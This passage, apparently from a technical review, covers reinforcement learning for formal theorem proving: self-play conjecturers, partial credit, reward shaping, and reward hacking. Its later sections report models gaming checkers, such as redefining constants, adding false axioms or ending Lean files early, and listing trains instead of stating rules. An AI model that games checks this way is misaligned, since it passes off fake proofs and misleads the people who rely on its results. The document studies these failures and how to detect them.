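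The gains carried over to other problems. On miniF2F, the final model solved 61.2% of the problems within 128 attempts, compared with 51.6% for a model that DeepSeek trained from the same starting model with reinforcement learning. Part of that gain came from adding miniF2F's practice problems to the training set, but a self-play run without them still reached 57.2%.

Undergraduate competition problems were still far too hard for the model, which solved only 8 of the 644 in PutnamBench with 3,200 attempts at each. By October 2026, Moalla and colleagues' system had solved 670 of the 672 problems in a newer version of PutnamBench, with one long run per problem. They left out miniF2F because current models solve nearly all of it. A fixed list of hard problems can therefore become useless for training within two years.

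### Conjectures that are hard but useless

A reward based only on pass rates encourages the conjecturer to make problems difficult in any way it can. The conjecturer in *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024), an earlier self-play project, has to keep making its problems harder because the prover learns from each proof it finds. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that these problems became longer and more complicated rather than deeper.

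*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in much longer runs, with 3,323 Lean statements as targets. For each target the prover has not yet solved, the conjecturer writes a simpler related problem, and the prover makes eight attempts at it. The conjecturer's reward is (1 − s) times a quality score, where s is the pass rate, but the reward is 0 if every attempt fails or if s is in the top 30% for that round. A third model, the Guide, scores quality by how closely the problem relates to the target and how clearly it is stated.

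Without the Guide, the share of conjectures whose conclusions were alternatives joined by "or" rose from less than 10% to more than 80%, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the target set. The prover had more solvable problems to train on than with the Guide, yet it solved fewer targets. Extrapolating the curves, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the run with the Guide would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets and the run without it 65.5%. This 1.6-point benefit is small, given that they treat differences below 1.1 points as uncertain. The Guide also needed human help, since they wrote its instructions after noting flaws in problems generated during a long test run.

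Showing the conjecturer an unsolved target mattered more. With neither the target nor the Guide, the conjecturer still produced many difficult but solvable problems, but the prover solved no more targets than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. So the problems have to exercise skills that the targets require, as well as have a pass rate in the right range.

The full method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. It solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the ordinary run never solved, although it made 8 million attempts to the ordinary run's 4 million. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the targets than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts per target. The larger model was not trained on the targets, so this comparison measures what long training on a fixed set can achieve rather than general ability.

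The prover's training method can also leave the conjecturer without useful feedback. When the prover was trained with a method similar to GRPO, its outputs quickly became almost identical, so most problems had a pass rate of 0 or 1 and gave the conjecturer no reward. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the prover only on accepted proofs of problems with a pass rate of at most 1/2.

Chen and Li examine when self-play can keep expanding what a model can prove. They treat theorems as points in a graph and join two theorems if every model of a given type has nearly the same success rate on both. The conjecturer moves from known theorems to their neighbours. Chen and Li prove that the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds under several assumptions. One is that, for every finite set of theorems, the number of edges leading out of the set is at least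 a fixed fraction of the sum of its theorems' neighbour counts.

An infinite tree in which every theorem has three neighbours meets this condition. An infinite square grid does not, because a block of L × L points has only 4L edges leading out, while its points' neighbour counts sum to 4L². If each round let a model prove every theorem one step further out, the number of theorems it could prove on a grid would grow only as the square of the number of rounds. Nobody has shown whether real mathematics is more like the tree or the grid.

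Exponential growth could also consist of variations on one kind of arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore propose counting the theorems within a few steps of anything the model can prove. Two models that can each prove six theorems score differently if one model's theorems all lie in one cluster and the other's are spread over two. They also describe a conjecturer that favours conjectures leading to many different theorems. This may be more principled than filtering by length.

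### Training on variants of one target

When the aim is to solve one particular problem, all the training can focus on it. After its general training, AlphaProof generates variants of the target problem and continues reinforcement learning on only the target and these variants (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). Successes on easier variants can improve the model while its pass rate on the target is still zero.

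In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2024) summarised an interview in which DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave examples of variants. If the target concerns all numbers of some kind, a variant might cover only the even ones, the rational ones, or those below some limit. Such variants are easier but not always helpful. If a variant covers only the numbers below 10, for instance, a proof can check each case separately, but that method can't prove the general statement.

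At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the system trained on variants of the contest problems during the contest until it found full solutions. Some problems took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. This result doesn't show how much the variants contributed.

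Bailey and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They describe AlphaProof's source of variants as a fixed model, meaning one that does not learn during the process, and they tested a fixed conjecturer in their own system. The fixed conjecturer helped the prover solve more targets than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but fewer than a conjecturer that kept learning. The prover soon mastered the kinds of problem the fixed conjecturer produced, and fewer of the new ones were useful.

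Stronger models have since reached this level without training on variants. Moalla and colleagues' system solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad in a single run each, without updating the model. Training on variants is now more likely to be worthwhile for smaller models, or for problems that the best available model can't solve.

### False statements

A false statement has a pass rate of 0, just like a true one that is too hard for the model. If the model can only submit proofs, a rule that keeps unsolved problems for later will keep false ones forever. Their share of the unsolved pool also grows as the model proves the true ones.

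Dong and Ma examined 20 randomly chosen statements that their model had not proved and found that 13 were unprovable. From this sample, they estimate that between 38.7% and 68.5% of the training set is provable. Their model proved 28.5% of the set, or an estimated 42% to 74% of the provable statements. Their method makes about half of its attempts on unproved statements. If the sample was typical, about a third of all attempts late in training were on unprovable statements.

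A false target wastes even more compute in the system of Bailey and colleagues, because the conjecturer also writes a new related problem each time the target comes up. They began with 5,000 statements and had a language model remove those it flagged as unprovable because of translation errors, which left 3,323. Such a filter takes little compute, but it can remove true statements that look wrong.

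Accepting disproofs as well as proofs is more reliable. When Moalla and colleagues ran their system on 236 statements listed as open problems, it proved eight and disproved several faulty ones. But some faulty statements are as hard to disprove as to prove, so it also makes sense to limit the share of attempts on problems the model has never solved.

### Forgetting easy problems

A model that moves on to harder problems may lose skills it needed for easier ones. Dong and Ma trained their prover only on proofs from the last three rounds and were concerned that it would forget earlier techniques. They periodically went back to the original model and retrained it on accepted proofs from all previous rounds, using at most 16 proofs per statement and only statements with a pass rate of at most 1/4. The pass-rate limit kept some difficulty in the training data.

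A common measure of progress, the share of statements proved at any time during training, can't detect forgetting. It never falls, even if the final model fails on problems that an earlier version solved. Dong and Ma report this measure, and Bailey and colleagues use the same kind of measure for their main results. Bailey and colleagues also tracked how many targets the current model could solve in eight attempts. This number rose steadily, so their model probably forgot little.

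The LongCat rule is riskier in this respect, because a problem that leaves the pool after two perfect rounds no longer gets tested. A simple precaution is to retest a small random sample of the dropped problems in each round and return any that the model now fails.

### From small problems to large ones

Starting with small problems is useful only if what the model learns also works on larger ones. Finding the gcd of two numbers below 100 takes at most nine divisions, as with 89 and 55. For numbers below 10,000 it can take 18, as with 6,765 and 4,181. To handle such a pair, a model trained only on numbers below 100 would have to do a longer calculation than any it had seen, with larger numbers. Amit and colleagues didn't test whether their models could do this, because they drew their test pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs.

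Prakash and Buvanesh trained on a mix of small and large graphs, so their result shows that small problems can help a model start learning, but not that small problems alone are enough. It is therefore safer to include some large problems in every round than to train on one size at a time. The share of attempts spent on large problems can grow as the model starts to solve them.

Large problems may also require the model to learn how to combine smaller results. With a limit of 32 attempts, LongCat-Flash-Prover solved 4.9% of PutnamBench when it wrote whole proofs without tools, 10.4% when it could use Lean's messages, and 28.9% when it split theorems into lemmas. Much of the gain on these harder theorems came from dividing them into pieces the model could already handle.

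A certificate checker makes it easy to measure transfer to larger problems. The test set should include sizes above the training range, with the pass rate reported separately for each size. For satisfiability, the ratio of clauses to variables should stay fixed as the number of variables grows. Otherwise, a drop in the pass rate could come from the change in ratio rather than in size.

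## Partial credit for rejected certificates

Training on easier problems can raise a pass rate of zero, and so can giving partial credit on the original problems. Partial credit rewards a rejected output according to some measure of progress, such as the share of clauses an assignment satisfies or the number of proof steps before the first error. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO can still learn from differences in partial credit. But partial credit also changes what the model is rewarded for, and for many kinds of certificate a high score on the measure has little to do with finding a valid one.

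### Near misses that prove nothing

In a 3-SAT formula, every clause involves three different variables, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, or about 184 out of 210. This is true even of formulas that no assignment can fully satisfy. If the reward is the share of satisfied clauses, a model that ignores the formula and writes random values earns 0.875 on average without certifying that the formula is satisfiable.

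A higher score doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to a solution either. Take n variables and these n clauses: x₁ is true; x₁ is false or x₂ is true; x₂ is false or x₃ is true; and so on up to xₙ. Setting every variable to false violates only the first clause, but every variable is wrong, because the only satisfying assignment sets them all to true. If the model then sets the variables to true one at a time, starting with x₁, each change before the last repairs one clause and breaks the next, so the score stays at n − 1 until xₙ changes.

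Partial credit for a refutation can be just as misleading. A refutation is a list of clauses, each of which must follow from earlier ones, ending in a contradiction. If the formula is satisfiable, a model could write 999 valid steps and then add the contradiction, so 99.9% of the steps would be valid even though the conclusion is false.

The greatest common divisor has a similar problem. For two numbers a and b whose gcd is 1, such as 987 and 610, a model can answer 1 with r = 0 and s = 0. The answer is positive and divides both numbers, and ra + sb is 0, only 1 away from the required value. A reward based on that distance would give almost full credit for two zeros on every such pair.

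### How much to pay

These examples all offer the model a safe strategy, which earns partial credit every time and never produces a certificate. Suppose the measure of progress gives it a score of q, and the reward function multiplies that score by c. The safe strategy then earns cq. An ambitious strategy tries for a real certificate, earning 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Its average reward is p, so it wins only if

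cq < p, or equivalently c < p/q.

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.3, c must be below 1/3. This is Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison between bluffing and honest attempts, with cq as the reward for the bluff. Partial credit has to be smallest for weak models, which would benefit from it most. At p = 0.01, c must be below about 0.011.

The calculation is too strict if failed ambitious attempts also earn something. If their average score is q′, the condition becomes

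p + (1 − p)cq′ > cq.

With q′ = 0.5 and the other values as before, the ambitious strategy wins for c up to 0.54. If q′ equals q, it wins for any c up to 1. So partial credit is dangerous only when the safe output scores higher than an honest failure.

Bonuses for correct format are usually harmless because they add the same amount to both strategies. An ambitious attempt can have the right format too, and an accepted one must have it. The bonus only has to be small enough that the model doesn't give up a valid certificate to get it, for instance by cutting its reasoning short to be sure of finishing in the right format. Once every output in a group has the right format, the bonus cancels when GRPO compares them.

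Another solution is to subtract the credit that the safe strategy earns. For 3-SAT, the reward function could give no credit for satisfying up to 7/8 of the clauses, then rise steadily to the maximum partial credit at 100%. On random formulas with 210 clauses, a random assignment would then score about 0.07 instead of 0.875, which raises the cap at p = 0.01 from 0.011 to about 0.14. This removes only the simplest safe strategy, because a model that learns to flip any variable that raises the score would still get much of the credit.

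The cap is also based on average rewards, but GRPO usually divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight of 16 attempts are safe and earn 0.9c, while the other eight are ambitious and all fail. The safe attempts then score +1 and the ambitious ones −1, whether c is 0.3 or 0.003. Eight ambitious attempts all fail 6% of the time when p is 30%, but 92% of the time when p is 1%. A small c therefore doesn't weaken GRPO's reinforcement of the safe strategy on hard problems. Without the division, the effect is proportional to c again.

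### Potential-based shaping

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) derives the form that extra rewards for progress must take to avoid changing which strategy is best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, quotes an earlier experiment that shows why the form matters. An agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not penalised for driving away from it, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

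The remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay for changes in potential. A step from s to s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Take γ = 1 for simplicity. Over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the extra rewards add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). A full circle on the bicycle now earns nothing. If the final state always has potential zero, every attempt from the same starting point gets the same total extra reward, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of strategies doesn't change. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse: apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change can make a worse strategy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

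The condition on the final state is essential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two goals, with rewards of 0 and 100. If the first goal has a potential of 1,000 and the second has 10, the totals are 1,000 and 110, and the agent learns to choose the wrong goal.

In a Lean proof, the potential could be minus the number of open goals. A proof starts with one goal, so Φ(s₀) = −1. Splitting the goal into two cases earns −1, and proving each case earns +1, for a total of +1. If the model gives up just after the split, setting the final potential to zero gives it +2 for stopping, so its total is also −1 + 2 = +1. The finished and abandoned proofs therefore earn the same total shaping reward, and only the original reward for acceptance differs between them.

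Partial credit on a final output falls outside the guarantee because it makes the final potential nonzero. Setting that potential to zero restores the guarantee but removes the credit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) shows this for tasks that give reward only at a goal, where zero final potentials give all attempts that miss the goal the same total reward. Its method gives up the guarantee to learn faster. For GRPO with one reward per attempt, shaping that keeps the guarantee has no effect, because every attempt at a problem starts from the same state and subtracting the group's mean removes the shared −Φ(s₀). Such shaping can help only if the training method assigns rewards to separate steps.

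### Closeness to a sum of squares

In *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations*, Zuo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to certify that polynomials are never negative by writing them as sums of squares, and based its reward entirely on resemblance.

They made more than a million training pairs by choosing the certificate first. The polynomials had 3 to 10 variables and degrees from 2 to 22. After a warm start on these pairs, they took the problems that the model still failed and trained on them with GRPO in three stages of increasing difficulty: 3–5 variables, then 6–8, then 9–10. The reward was

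R = 0.9/(1 + 0.5d) + 0.1F − P.

Here d is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the target's coefficients and those of the model's proposal after multiplying it out. F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. P is a penalty for missing or extra terms, with a further 0.5 if the proposal has too high a degree or contains a variable that isn't in the target.

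An example in their prompt gives (x + 2.99)² + (2x + 3y)² as an acceptable way to write 5x² + 12xy + 6x + 9y² + 9 as a sum of squares. Multiplied out, the answer has 5.98x instead of 6x and 8.9401 instead of 9, so d is about 0.063 and the reward is about 0.97. An exact checker would reject the answer, although replacing 2.99 with 3 makes it correct.

The same reward can be almost as high when no certificate exists. The polynomial x² + 2x + 0.99 equals −0.01 at x = −1, so it isn't a sum of squares. The proposal (x + 1)² differs from it only by 0.01 in the constant term and would earn more than 0.99. Zuo and colleagues avoid this in training because they construct every polynomial as a sum of squares.

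At test time, the model proposes 32 sums for each polynomial. A numerical method adjusts the coefficients of the closest ones until the mismatch is below 10⁻¹⁵, and another program then looks for exact fractions to use as coefficients. Lean checks that the resulting sum equals the polynomial and can't be negative, so the partial credit can't lead to a false proof. At worst, it trains the model to make proposals that the later programs can't repair.

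Resemblance to a valid certificate is a better guide to partial credit for sums of squares than for satisfiability. By a theorem, if a polynomial would remain a sum of squares after small changes to its coefficients, any sufficiently close approximate certificate can lead to an exact one. A polynomial that touches zero, as the one in the prompt does at x = −3, y = 2, may not tolerate such changes. Zuo and colleagues use a different recovery method for such cases.

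They tested the system on 102 inequalities from competitions and the mathematical literature and on 420 synthetic ones.

| Training | Competitions and literature | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a warm start | 34.3% | 14.8% |
| Warm start only | 40.2% | 21.2% |
| Warm start, then GRPO in mixed order | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| Warm start, then GRPO from easy to hard | 43.1% | 26.0% |

With GRPO and the ordered stages, the model solved 3 more problems in the first set and 20 more in the second than with the warm start alone. Zuo and colleagues didn't train a version that earned reward only for an exact certificate, so these results don't show how much the closeness reward helped. On problems with three variables, the trained system solved 44.1%, while the older programs Maple and Z3 each solved 97.6%. It solved more than either program on problems with four to nine variables, apart from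 one figure for Z3 that looks like a misprint.

A different reward function could keep the advantage of repair without rewarding proposals that merely resemble certificates. The training program could run the repair step on each proposal and give a reward only if it produced an exact certificate. This would take more compute per attempt, but a proposal for x² + 2x + 0.99 would receive no reward.

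### Scoring each step of a Lean proof

Lean can report where a proof goes wrong as well as whether it passes. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into a separate score for each tactic:

- In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1.
- In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05.
- In a rejected proof, the tactic with the first error and every tactic after it score −0.1.

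The last rule applies even if Lean reports no error in a later tactic. Kim and Yun reason that the model based everything after the error on an invalid beginning. The rule can be unfair to a proof by cases, where the second case may be fine even though the first failed.

The training program takes each tactic's score and subtracts the share of the group's proofs that Lean accepted. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO score, but only at the tactic's first token. That token is usually part of the tactic's name, so it reflects the choice of method. If Lean accepts one proof out of four, ordinary GRPO gives +1.73 to the accepted proof and −0.58 to each of the others. With the added term, the first token of each tactic in the accepted proof gets about +2.48. In a rejected proof, the first token gets −0.88 for tactics before the error and −0.93 for tactics from the error on.

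The valid steps of a rejected proof still lose probability, only slightly less than the invalid ones. A model earns nothing by playing safe with valid but pointless steps, so the cap on partial credit isn't a concern. When all four proofs fail, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but this method makes every tactic less likely and pushes down those from the error onwards twice as hard.

Kim and Yun started from Dong and Ma's self-play model, which has 7 billion parameters, and trained it on 10,000 statements. The table shows the share of problems solved within 32 and 64 attempts on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems.

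| Training | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| GRPO with tactic scores | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| The same, without the first-error rule | 56.4% | 58.2% | 17.4% | 18.3% |
| The same, with −0.1 for every tactic in a rejected proof | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |

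Tactic scores outperformed ordinary GRPO in three of the four columns, but by at most 1.4 percentage points, or about three problems on miniF2F. With a second starting model, the gains were 0.4 to 1.0 points. Many of these differences are about as large as the spread between repeated measurements.

The last row of the table is the most informative. It removes the distinction between valid and invalid steps, so a rejected proof gets no partial credit. On miniF2F, the result without the distinction is slightly better with 32 attempts and slightly worse with 64, so much of the gain there probably comes from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet, the distinction improved the result by about one percentage point, or roughly two problems.

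Kim and Yun also describe a proof in which the tactic scores didn't reflect the real mistake. The theorem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an unknown function on the integers. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the assumption, simplified the results, and called a tactic for linear arithmetic, which can't solve this kind of problem. Only that call got the larger penalty, although the substitutions, while valid, were no use for the proof.

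They relate their scores to potential-based shaping, where the ideal potential is the probability that the model will complete the proof from its current state. This potential rises as long as the steps are valid and drops to zero at the first error. They claim no guarantee, and the actual scores don't meet the condition for one, which is that a potential depends only on the state. The same opening tactic scores 1 if the rest of the proof succeeds and −0.05 if it fails.

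### Finer rewards for accepted proofs

In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried other measures based on Lean's reports. Their model writes a proof, reads Lean's messages and revises the proof if it failed. The basic reward depended on whether the proof passed, with a smaller bonus for format (about 0.2, compared with 1.0 for passing). Training with this reward raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 63.1% to 68.4% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem.

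They then added three finer rewards, one at a time:

| Added reward | miniF2F, 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 68.4% |
| Number of tactics | 69.2% |
| Average power of the tactics | 68.0% |
| Share of open goals that the tactics close | 67.2% |

On 244 problems, these changes amount to two more problems solved, one fewer and three fewer. Ji and colleagues call the first a slight gain, but with one result per reward, chance could explain all three. It is also unclear whether the first reward favours short or long proofs, because Ji and colleagues describe short proofs as better, but their formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour long ones.

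The experiment is sometimes relevant to partial credit, but only by analogy, because only accepted proofs received the finer rewards. A rejected proof received the same reward however many goals it had closed. Ji and colleagues tested whether ranking valid proofs by style helps, and their measures of style were crude. For example, a tactic that splits a goal into two cases scores zero for closing goals, although many good proofs begin that way.

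### Paying for proved pieces

A proved lemma stays proved whatever the model does next, so a later attempt can build on it. In a nearly satisfied formula, by contrast, changing a variable to fix one clause may make another false, as in the chain of clauses above. The lemma's proof is also a complete certificate for a smaller statement, so the checker's soundness applies to it in full.

Valid tactics fall between the two. When Lean accepts a tactic, it has confirmed that the theorem follows from the remaining goals, but not that those goals can be proved. For instance, a model asked to prove that 2 is even or odd may choose to prove that it is odd. Lean accepts this choice, even though the proof can no longer succeed from there. Counting valid tactics therefore measures progress less reliably than counting fully proved goals.

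Even a complete proof of a lemma deserves credit only if the lemma matters. If the model can choose its own lemmas, it can earn reward by proving trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 2. The environment should therefore fix in advance which pieces earn credit, and choose ones that a full certificate needs. Li and colleagues give credit for proving that an object lacks the removed hypothesis, and Ma and colleagues give credit for proved obligations. Both schemes meet both conditions.

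Ma and colleagues' large gain on code generation is the best evidence that such partial credit can help, although they gained little on annotation repair. By contrast, Zouak and colleagues gave credit for satisfied hypotheses and saw no clear increase in refutations. A program confirmed each hypothesis there too, but an object that satisfies the hypotheses may also satisfy the conclusion, in which case it is not a counterexample.

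For many theorems, nobody can list the necessary lemmas in advance. Another language model can instead judge whether an attempt has made progress, as in *IneqAgent* (2026), a system that searches for Lean proofs of inequalities. The judge compares each attempt with the previous one and gives a score from 0 to 1. It is instructed to check claims of progress against Lean's result, and to give no credit for longer text, cosmetic edits or deleting a placeholder without supplying the missing proof. *IneqAgent* uses the scores to guide its search, so a mistaken score wastes some attempts. If the scores were used as a training reward, the same mistake would teach the model to write whatever the judge overrates.

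## Outputs that pass without proving the statement

A model can also earn the full reward without making any progress on the problem. If it replaces a theorem with an easier one and proves that instead, the kernel will accept the proof, and the model gets its reward unless another test catches the change. The fault here is in the surrounding code, which decides what the kernel receives, and the kernel itself works as designed. Bugs in the kernel need other remedies, such as a second, independent kernel.

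Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises the measured reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. The term doesn't imply intent, since training reinforces any output that passes the checker.

### A sudden jump in the pass rate

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports that the share of training attempts that passed rose sharply around step 80 of reinforcement learning. The team found that the reward function checked only whether Lean accepted the file and whether the target theorem in it matched the original, so the model could edit everything else.

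The model was allowed to write above the theorem because long proofs often need helper lemmas and new definitions, which have to come first. But the meaning of a theorem depends on what comes before it in the file.

The team's examples use a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. S is a non-empty set of positive whole numbers, and for every n in S, all positive divisors of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ are also in S. The task is to prove that S contains every positive whole number. Suppose the file defines 2025 under a name such as "year", and the model changes the definition to 15. The difference is then always 0, and every positive whole number divides 0, so the theorem becomes trivial. A test that compares only the text of the theorem will not detect the change.

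The team found nine patterns of cheating, which fall into five kinds.

| What the model does | Patterns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the statement | 1 | Gives a trivial theorem the name of the real one |
| Changes definitions that the statement uses | 3 | Gives a constant a new value; makes "divides" true of any two numbers |
| Adds assumptions | 2 | Declares a false claim as an axiom; adds a contradictory premise to the whole file |
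| Stops or disables the check | 2 | Ends the file before the theorem; switches off the test for circular reasoning |
| Alters the language | 1 | Adds syntax that changes how Lean reads the file |

A perfect kernel would not prevent these outputs. When the model changes a definition, the theorem does follow from the new definition. When it ends the file early, the kernel never receives the theorem. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends checking that list. This check would expose a false axiom but not a changed definition.

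They also describe a failure that required no tampering with the file's definitions. In Lean versions before 4.20, a tactic that searches for useful lemmas could report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

The LongCat team wrote a parser that breaks a Lean file into its parts and compares them with the original problem. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. They then had two versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems, one trained with the old reward until step 100 and the other trained with the repaired reward from step 80 to step 96.

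| Tests passed | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The theorem also matches | 999 | 702 |
| The structural check also finds no cheating | 286 | 499 |

The repaired model produced 297 fewer apparent proofs than the hacking model but 213 more real ones, so a comparison by the old reward would have wrongly favored the hacking model. The old test for a changed theorem flagged only 4 of the hacking model's outputs, and the structural check flagged another 713.

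*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* defines a hack rate, the share of accepted outputs that fail a stricter test. When acceptance means passing the old tests, the hack rate was 71% for the hacking model and 29% for the repaired one. In the repaired model, 203 outputs still passed the old tests and failed the new one. The jump began around step 80, so the model at the checkpoint the team returned to may already have learned some of the tricks, and 16 steps may be too few to unlearn them. The structural check may also reject some legitimate proofs. The team doesn't give the same figures for step 80, so how much the hack rate had changed since then is unclear.

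### Why cheating spreads quickly

A model that learns to add a false axiom can use it to prove any theorem, while learning from a valid proof mostly helps with similar theorems. Training also reinforces cheating most strongly on the hardest problems, where a fake proof may be the only accepted attempt in its group.

Once nearly every output passes, learning to produce genuine proofs also slows down. If every problem had the hacking model's pass rate of 97.6%, about two thirds of groups of 16 would contain only passes and provide no training signal.

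*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one study it cites, researchers trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted outputs containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

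Random errors often do much less damage, because the model can't learn to cause them. In another study, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when trained without errors. But a different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

### Statements that are weaker than the task

Protecting the statement doesn't help if it was already faulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests on five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems. The tests raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced machine-checked evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. These counts include duplicates, because the variants share many problems.

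A contradiction in a problem's assumptions lets the model prove any conclusion. For example, one problem about repeating sequences assumed that no number smaller than N was a period. The file's definition of "period" made this impossible, so a proof could ignore the rest of the problem. Lean's arithmetic conventions cause other faults. With natural numbers, 2 − 3 and 2/0 both equal 0, so a formula that looks right can have an unintended meaning.

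Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement cannot be proved, but if the reward function also accepts disproofs, the model can earn full reward with this trivial counterexample.

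A specification can also give away the answer. The thesis on Dafny describes a task to calculate the remaining area of a farm. The specification included a function that computed the area, and it required the program's result to equal the function's output. The model wrote a program that just called the function. The program was correct, so accepting it was not a false accept, but the model could earn the reward without working out the formula.

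In some tasks, the checker always tests something weaker than what the instructions ask for. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with puzzles that describe some trains and their cars and label each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The ordinary checker applies the rule to the listed trains and accepts it if every label is right. It therefore also accepts a plain list of the eastbound trains, although the instructions ask for a general pattern.

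Helff and colleagues detect such lists by renaming all the trains and cars, keeping properties such as colour the same, and testing the output again. A general rule still works, but a list fails because the names in it no longer exist. They call an output a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check but fails after renaming.

They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 models, several open models and some older ones on 1,000 puzzles. "Effort" in the table is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

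| Model | General rule found, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary checker would have given GPT-5 nano about 77% on the hardest puzzles, although the model had found a general rule for only 3% of them. GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts at higher effort, but it also found many more general rules. Some shortcuts were hard to spot. In one, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, but its condition was a list of particular cars.

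Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the outputs of eight models that, as far as they could tell, had not been trained with verifiable rewards. They conclude that this kind of training causes the shortcuts. The comparison is weak evidence, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models that were trained with verifiable rewards also produced no shortcuts.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the checker with renamed objects. They scored both copies out of 10 with both checkers. For the copy rewarded by the ordinary checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. For the other copy, the gap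 stayed close to zero. This was one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the reward.

The renaming test is useful only when the output shouldn't depend on names. A two-colouring has to name the vertices, so a valid one would fail it.

### When the model writes the specification

Most software comes without a formal specification, so a model may be asked to write one along with the program and the proof. Verification then shows only that the program meets the specification the model wrote.

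One of the Dafny tasks is a list search that returns the position of the first x, or the length of the list if x is absent. Ma and colleagues specify it with three guarantees: the result is between 0 and the length of the list; if the result is a position in the list, the entry there is x; and no earlier entry is x. Only the right answer satisfies all three. If the model omits the third guarantee, a program that always returns the length will verify, because the second guarantee applies only when the result is a position in the list. If the model omits the second, a program that always returns 0 will verify, because no entry comes before position 0. The model can also keep all three guarantees but require the list to be empty, which makes both programs correct.

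If the reward depends only on acceptance, the model has an incentive to write empty specifications, which guarantee nothing or exclude every input. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications and gives no reward to empty ones. Otherwise, an empty specification that verifies could score higher than a meaningful one that doesn't. But a ban on particular phrases is easy to get around. For example, a guarantee that the result is "negative or at least 0" is just as empty as no guarantee.

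Models write weak specifications even without this incentive. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write a formal specification for each of the 500 real software issues behind the SWE-Proof tasks, using the issue and the existing code. Three language-model auditors judged each specification, and 56% passed on average across three verification tools.

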